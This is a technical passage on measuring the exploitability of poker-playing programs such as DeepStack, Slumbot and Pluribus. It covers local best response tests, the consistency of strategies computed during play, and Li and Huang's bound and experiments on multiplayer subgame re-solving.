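| Agent | Fold or call only | From the turn: fold, call, pot bet, all-in | From the turn: 56 bet sizes | 56 bet sizes on the flop only |
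|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

The test won more than 3,000 from each of the first three programs with at least one setting, but it won nothing from DeepStack. The setting in the last column targeted the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its neural networks. Changing the bets DeepStack considered for its own next action also made no clear difference.

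The Full Cards row shows why a negative result doesn't prove that an agent is safe. That program doesn't group hands, but its strategy includes only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Local best response lost 536 against it using the same four actions, while a full best response limited to those actions wins 90. So an agent can beat local best response easily and still be exploitable, and DeepStack's −383 in the same setting is compatible with a weakness of 90 or more. Testing with 56 bet sizes exposes Full Cards because it has to translate unfamiliar bets, but it didn't hurt DeepStack. The test is therefore good evidence that DeepStack avoids the large errors caused by grouping hands and translating bets.

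### Stronger tests

Newer tests drop local best response's assumption that nobody bets again. Timbers and colleagues train a network to exploit one fixed agent and combine it with a search that samples the agent's hands from its exact range. Against a hold'em player who acts at random, this approximate best response found 99% of the exploitability, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player who always calls, it found only 69%, while local best response found 99% because its assumption is exactly right in that case. Timbers and colleagues add that the amount of training needed to find a weakness is also informative, since a chess player who loses to one clever line is as exploitable as one who always resigns, but the weakness is much harder to find.

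Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) test a strategy with the methods used for re-solving in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. Their test searches a few actions ahead with the agent's strategy fixed in that part of the game, and a value function supplies the results beyond it. The test needs no gadget game because the agent's strategy, and therefore its range, is known. With an exact value function, the counter-strategy it finds never earns less than the value of the game. Local best response lacks this guarantee, and in Leduc hold'em it stopped finding gains against CFR strategies from about 34 iterations onward, although they were still exploitable.

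Against a newer version of Slumbot, the new test won 1,774 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 1,388 for local best response and 1,259 for the approximate best response. Searching deeper doesn't always help, because an early mistake by the agent can draw the search away from a much larger mistake elsewhere in the game.

None of these stronger results is about DeepStack. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *OpenHoldem* that DeepStack's designers released code for Leduc hold'em but not the training code or the model for no-limit hold'em. Li and colleagues had to rebuild the program, using 120 graphics processors for several weeks to generate training data. A stronger test of a rebuilt version would measure the new networks rather than the original ones, so the original's exploitability remains unknown.

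Local best response is still in use. *Student of Games* reports that its program beat local best response, which Slumbot failed to do. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) applies the test to no-limit hold'em with the same four actions, again waiting until the turn to bet. For other large games, *NashPG* (2025) trains a new reinforcement-learning opponent against the fixed agent. These tests give lower bounds on exploitability, so they can prove that a strategy has a weakness but not that it has none.

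### Programs that compute their strategy during play

Calculating exploitability exactly requires the agent's strategy at every information set. When a program computes its strategy during play, researchers often query it at each information set and record the results in a table. The table describes the program only if those results don't depend on earlier games.

*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* shows that a program can be exploitable in play even when the strategy table built by querying it has zero exploitability. Its example is a version of matching pennies that works like the earlier Coin Toss game with red and black cards. Chance shows both players one of two signals before the agent chooses, and the agent is unexploitable if it picks Heads half the time on average over the two signals. The program, PlayCache, picks Heads for whichever signal it sees first and Tails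 for the other, then remembers both choices. Querying it on both signals, in either order, gives a table with one Heads and one Tails, which has zero exploitability. But in a real match PlayCache always starts with Heads, so an opponent who knows this is certain to win the first game.

The paper distinguishes three ways in which a program can agree with equilibrium play:

- **Local consistency:** each answer, taken alone, belongs to some equilibrium. This gives no protection in games with hidden information.
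- **Global consistency:** after any match, all the answers the program has given fit a single equilibrium. PlayCache meets this condition. Such a program can lose early, but its total extra loss is limited to the number of its information sets times the spread of payoffs. In this game that is 2 × 2 = 4, so the average loss over 100 games is at most 0.04.
- **Strong global consistency:** the program follows one equilibrium that is fixed before play, even if nobody has written it down. Only here does the exploitability of the table equal the program's true worst case.

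Online outcome sampling, an earlier method, is only locally consistent. It runs CFR during play but samples more often near the current information set, so it can settle on a different equilibrium at each information set. In the game with two signals, each of its solutions had an exploitability of about 0.001, but the strategy assembled from them had an exploitability of 0.17 after a million iterations, and more iterations didn't help.

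*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* places DeepStack and Libratus in the strongest group because of their safe re-solving, and ReBeL because it imitates the iterations of CFR-D. DeepStack also fits because its calculation is deterministic. Moravčík and colleagues explain that the same situation always produces the same probabilities, so the program has a single fixed strategy without storing it.

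A program that learns about its opponent has no fixed strategy, because each of its choices depends on every earlier game. Testing it properly means finding a best response to a whole match, and Schmid notes that this response game grows exponentially with the length of the match. A limit that holds on every hand, such as a budget on exploitability, is therefore much easier to verify for such a program than a limit on the match as a whole.

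### Three or more players

With three or more players, limiting one opponent's winnings no longer limits the agent's losses. A single strategy has no exploitability in the usual sense, so Li and Huang measure all the players' strategies together. For each player, they calculate how much that player could gain by switching strategy to a best response while the others keep theirs. The best-response gap is the largest of these gains, which is zero at an equilibrium.

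Their example has an agent and two opponents, J and K. The agent chooses between Pass and Act, J chooses at the same time between Stay and Leave, and K has no choice.

| Agent | J | Agent's payoff | J's payoff | K's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Stay or Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act | Stay | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Act | Leave | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the blueprint, the agent passes and J stays. Nobody can gain by switching, so the gap is 0. Acting also earns the agent 0 as long as J stays, so a re-solve may return Act. J then loses 1 by staying and could avoid the loss by leaving, so the gap rises to 1.

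J's margin is 0, because J could get 0 under the blueprint and can still get 0 by leaving. The only negative margin is K's, at −1, because K receives what J loses. Judging J's safety by J's margin alone would therefore miss the harm, so the agent has to add up the violations of all its opponents.

### The four-term bound

Li and Huang prove that re-solving one subgame raises the gap by at most

*A* + ε + Σ *M* + Θ

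- *A* is what the agent could have gained over the blueprint by changing its strategy in this subgame, with everyone else following the blueprint.
- ε is the part of that gain the solver failed to collect.
- Σ *M* adds up the weighted violations from the check, one total for each opponent.
- Θ limits how much the update can change the players' combined payoff. It is zero if payoffs always add up to the same number, as in poker without a rake (the house's cut of each pot).

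In the proof, a player's possible gain is the value of a best response minus the player's current payoff. The agent's best-response value doesn't change, because nobody else's strategy does. Each opponent's rises by at most that opponent's *M*, by the same argument as with two players. But an opponent's current payoff may also fall, which increases that opponent's possible gain. If payoffs add up to a constant, the payoff can fall only by as much as the other players' payoffs rise, which is at most *A* − ε for the agent and *M* for each other opponent. Adding these amounts gives a tighter limit, the larger of ε and *A* − ε + Σ *M* + Θ. In the example with J and K, Σ *M* is 1 and every other term is zero, so the limit equals the rise in the gap.

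The term *A* matters even with two players and no negative margins. Suppose the opponent can either leave and win 1 from the agent, or enter a subgame where only the agent acts and can take 0 or win 1. In the blueprint, the opponent enters and the agent takes 0. Each player could gain 1 by switching, so the gap is 1. The re-solved agent wins 1 instead, which lowers the opponent's value for entering from 0 to −1 and gives a margin of +1. But the opponent in the blueprint still enters, so it now loses 1 and could gain 2 by leaving, which raises the gap to 2.

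This doesn't contradict the usual safety theorem. A best-responding opponent leaves and wins 1 against either version of the agent, so the agent's exploitability is zero before and after re-solving. The mistake in the blueprint's opponent strategy now loses more, and the gap counts that loss while the safety theorem doesn't. With two players, the agent can ignore the gap, but with three or more it has no separate measure of its own strategy to use instead.

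### How often multiplayer re-solving did harm

Li and Huang tested re-solving in three-player Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, using blueprints from 10 to 1,000 CFR iterations, some with added random play. They called an update harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and accepted it if their check bounded the rise at 0.02 antes.

The check they used is tighter than the four-term bound. For each player, it takes the gain available under the blueprint, subtracts any rise in that player's payoff, and adds *M* if the player is an opponent. The largest result across players is an upper bound on the new gap.

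| Game | Method | Harmful updates | Updates the check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn | Standard gadget game with opt-outs | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn | Gadget game, deal based on all players' ranges | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc | Best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc | Standard gadget game with opt-outs | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc | Gadget game, deal based on all players' ranges | 2% | 87% |

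The check accepted no harmful updates, as the theorem guarantees, because the limit is never below the actual rise. However, it also rejected many harmless ones. With the standard gadget game, it rejected 59% of updates in Kuhn, about half of them harmless, and 14% in Leduc, about six in seven of them harmless. A simpler precaution is to move only a quarter of the way from the blueprint to the new strategy. In Kuhn, this cut the share of harmful updates from the standard gadget from 29% to 2%.

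The standard gadget game still does harm partly because of how it deals hands. With two players, weighting the agent's hands by the agent's earlier choices gives the opponent the right beliefs. With two opponents, J and K, J's beliefs must also reflect K's earlier choices and K's must reflect J's, and no single deal satisfies both. In one near-equilibrium example, the gadget game gave margins of −0.46 and −0.74 for a strategy identical to the blueprint. The separate best-response pass, which weights each opponent's hands correctly, found violations below 0.0004.

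In six-player Kuhn poker, the median solve took 170 minutes and the check about 27 seconds. Calculating the gap of the whole game took about as long as the check, because the subgame makes up most of this small game. The check should save time in larger games. When Li and Huang enlarged the game around a fixed subgame, the check stayed at 2 milliseconds while the exact calculation grew to 145 milliseconds.

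Pluribus, the program that beat professionals at six-player hold'em, re-solves without such a guarantee. Even with the check, the protection would be weaker than in a two-player game. A small gap means that no player gains much by changing strategy alone, but it doesn't limit how much the agent loses when several opponents depart from the blueprint at once.
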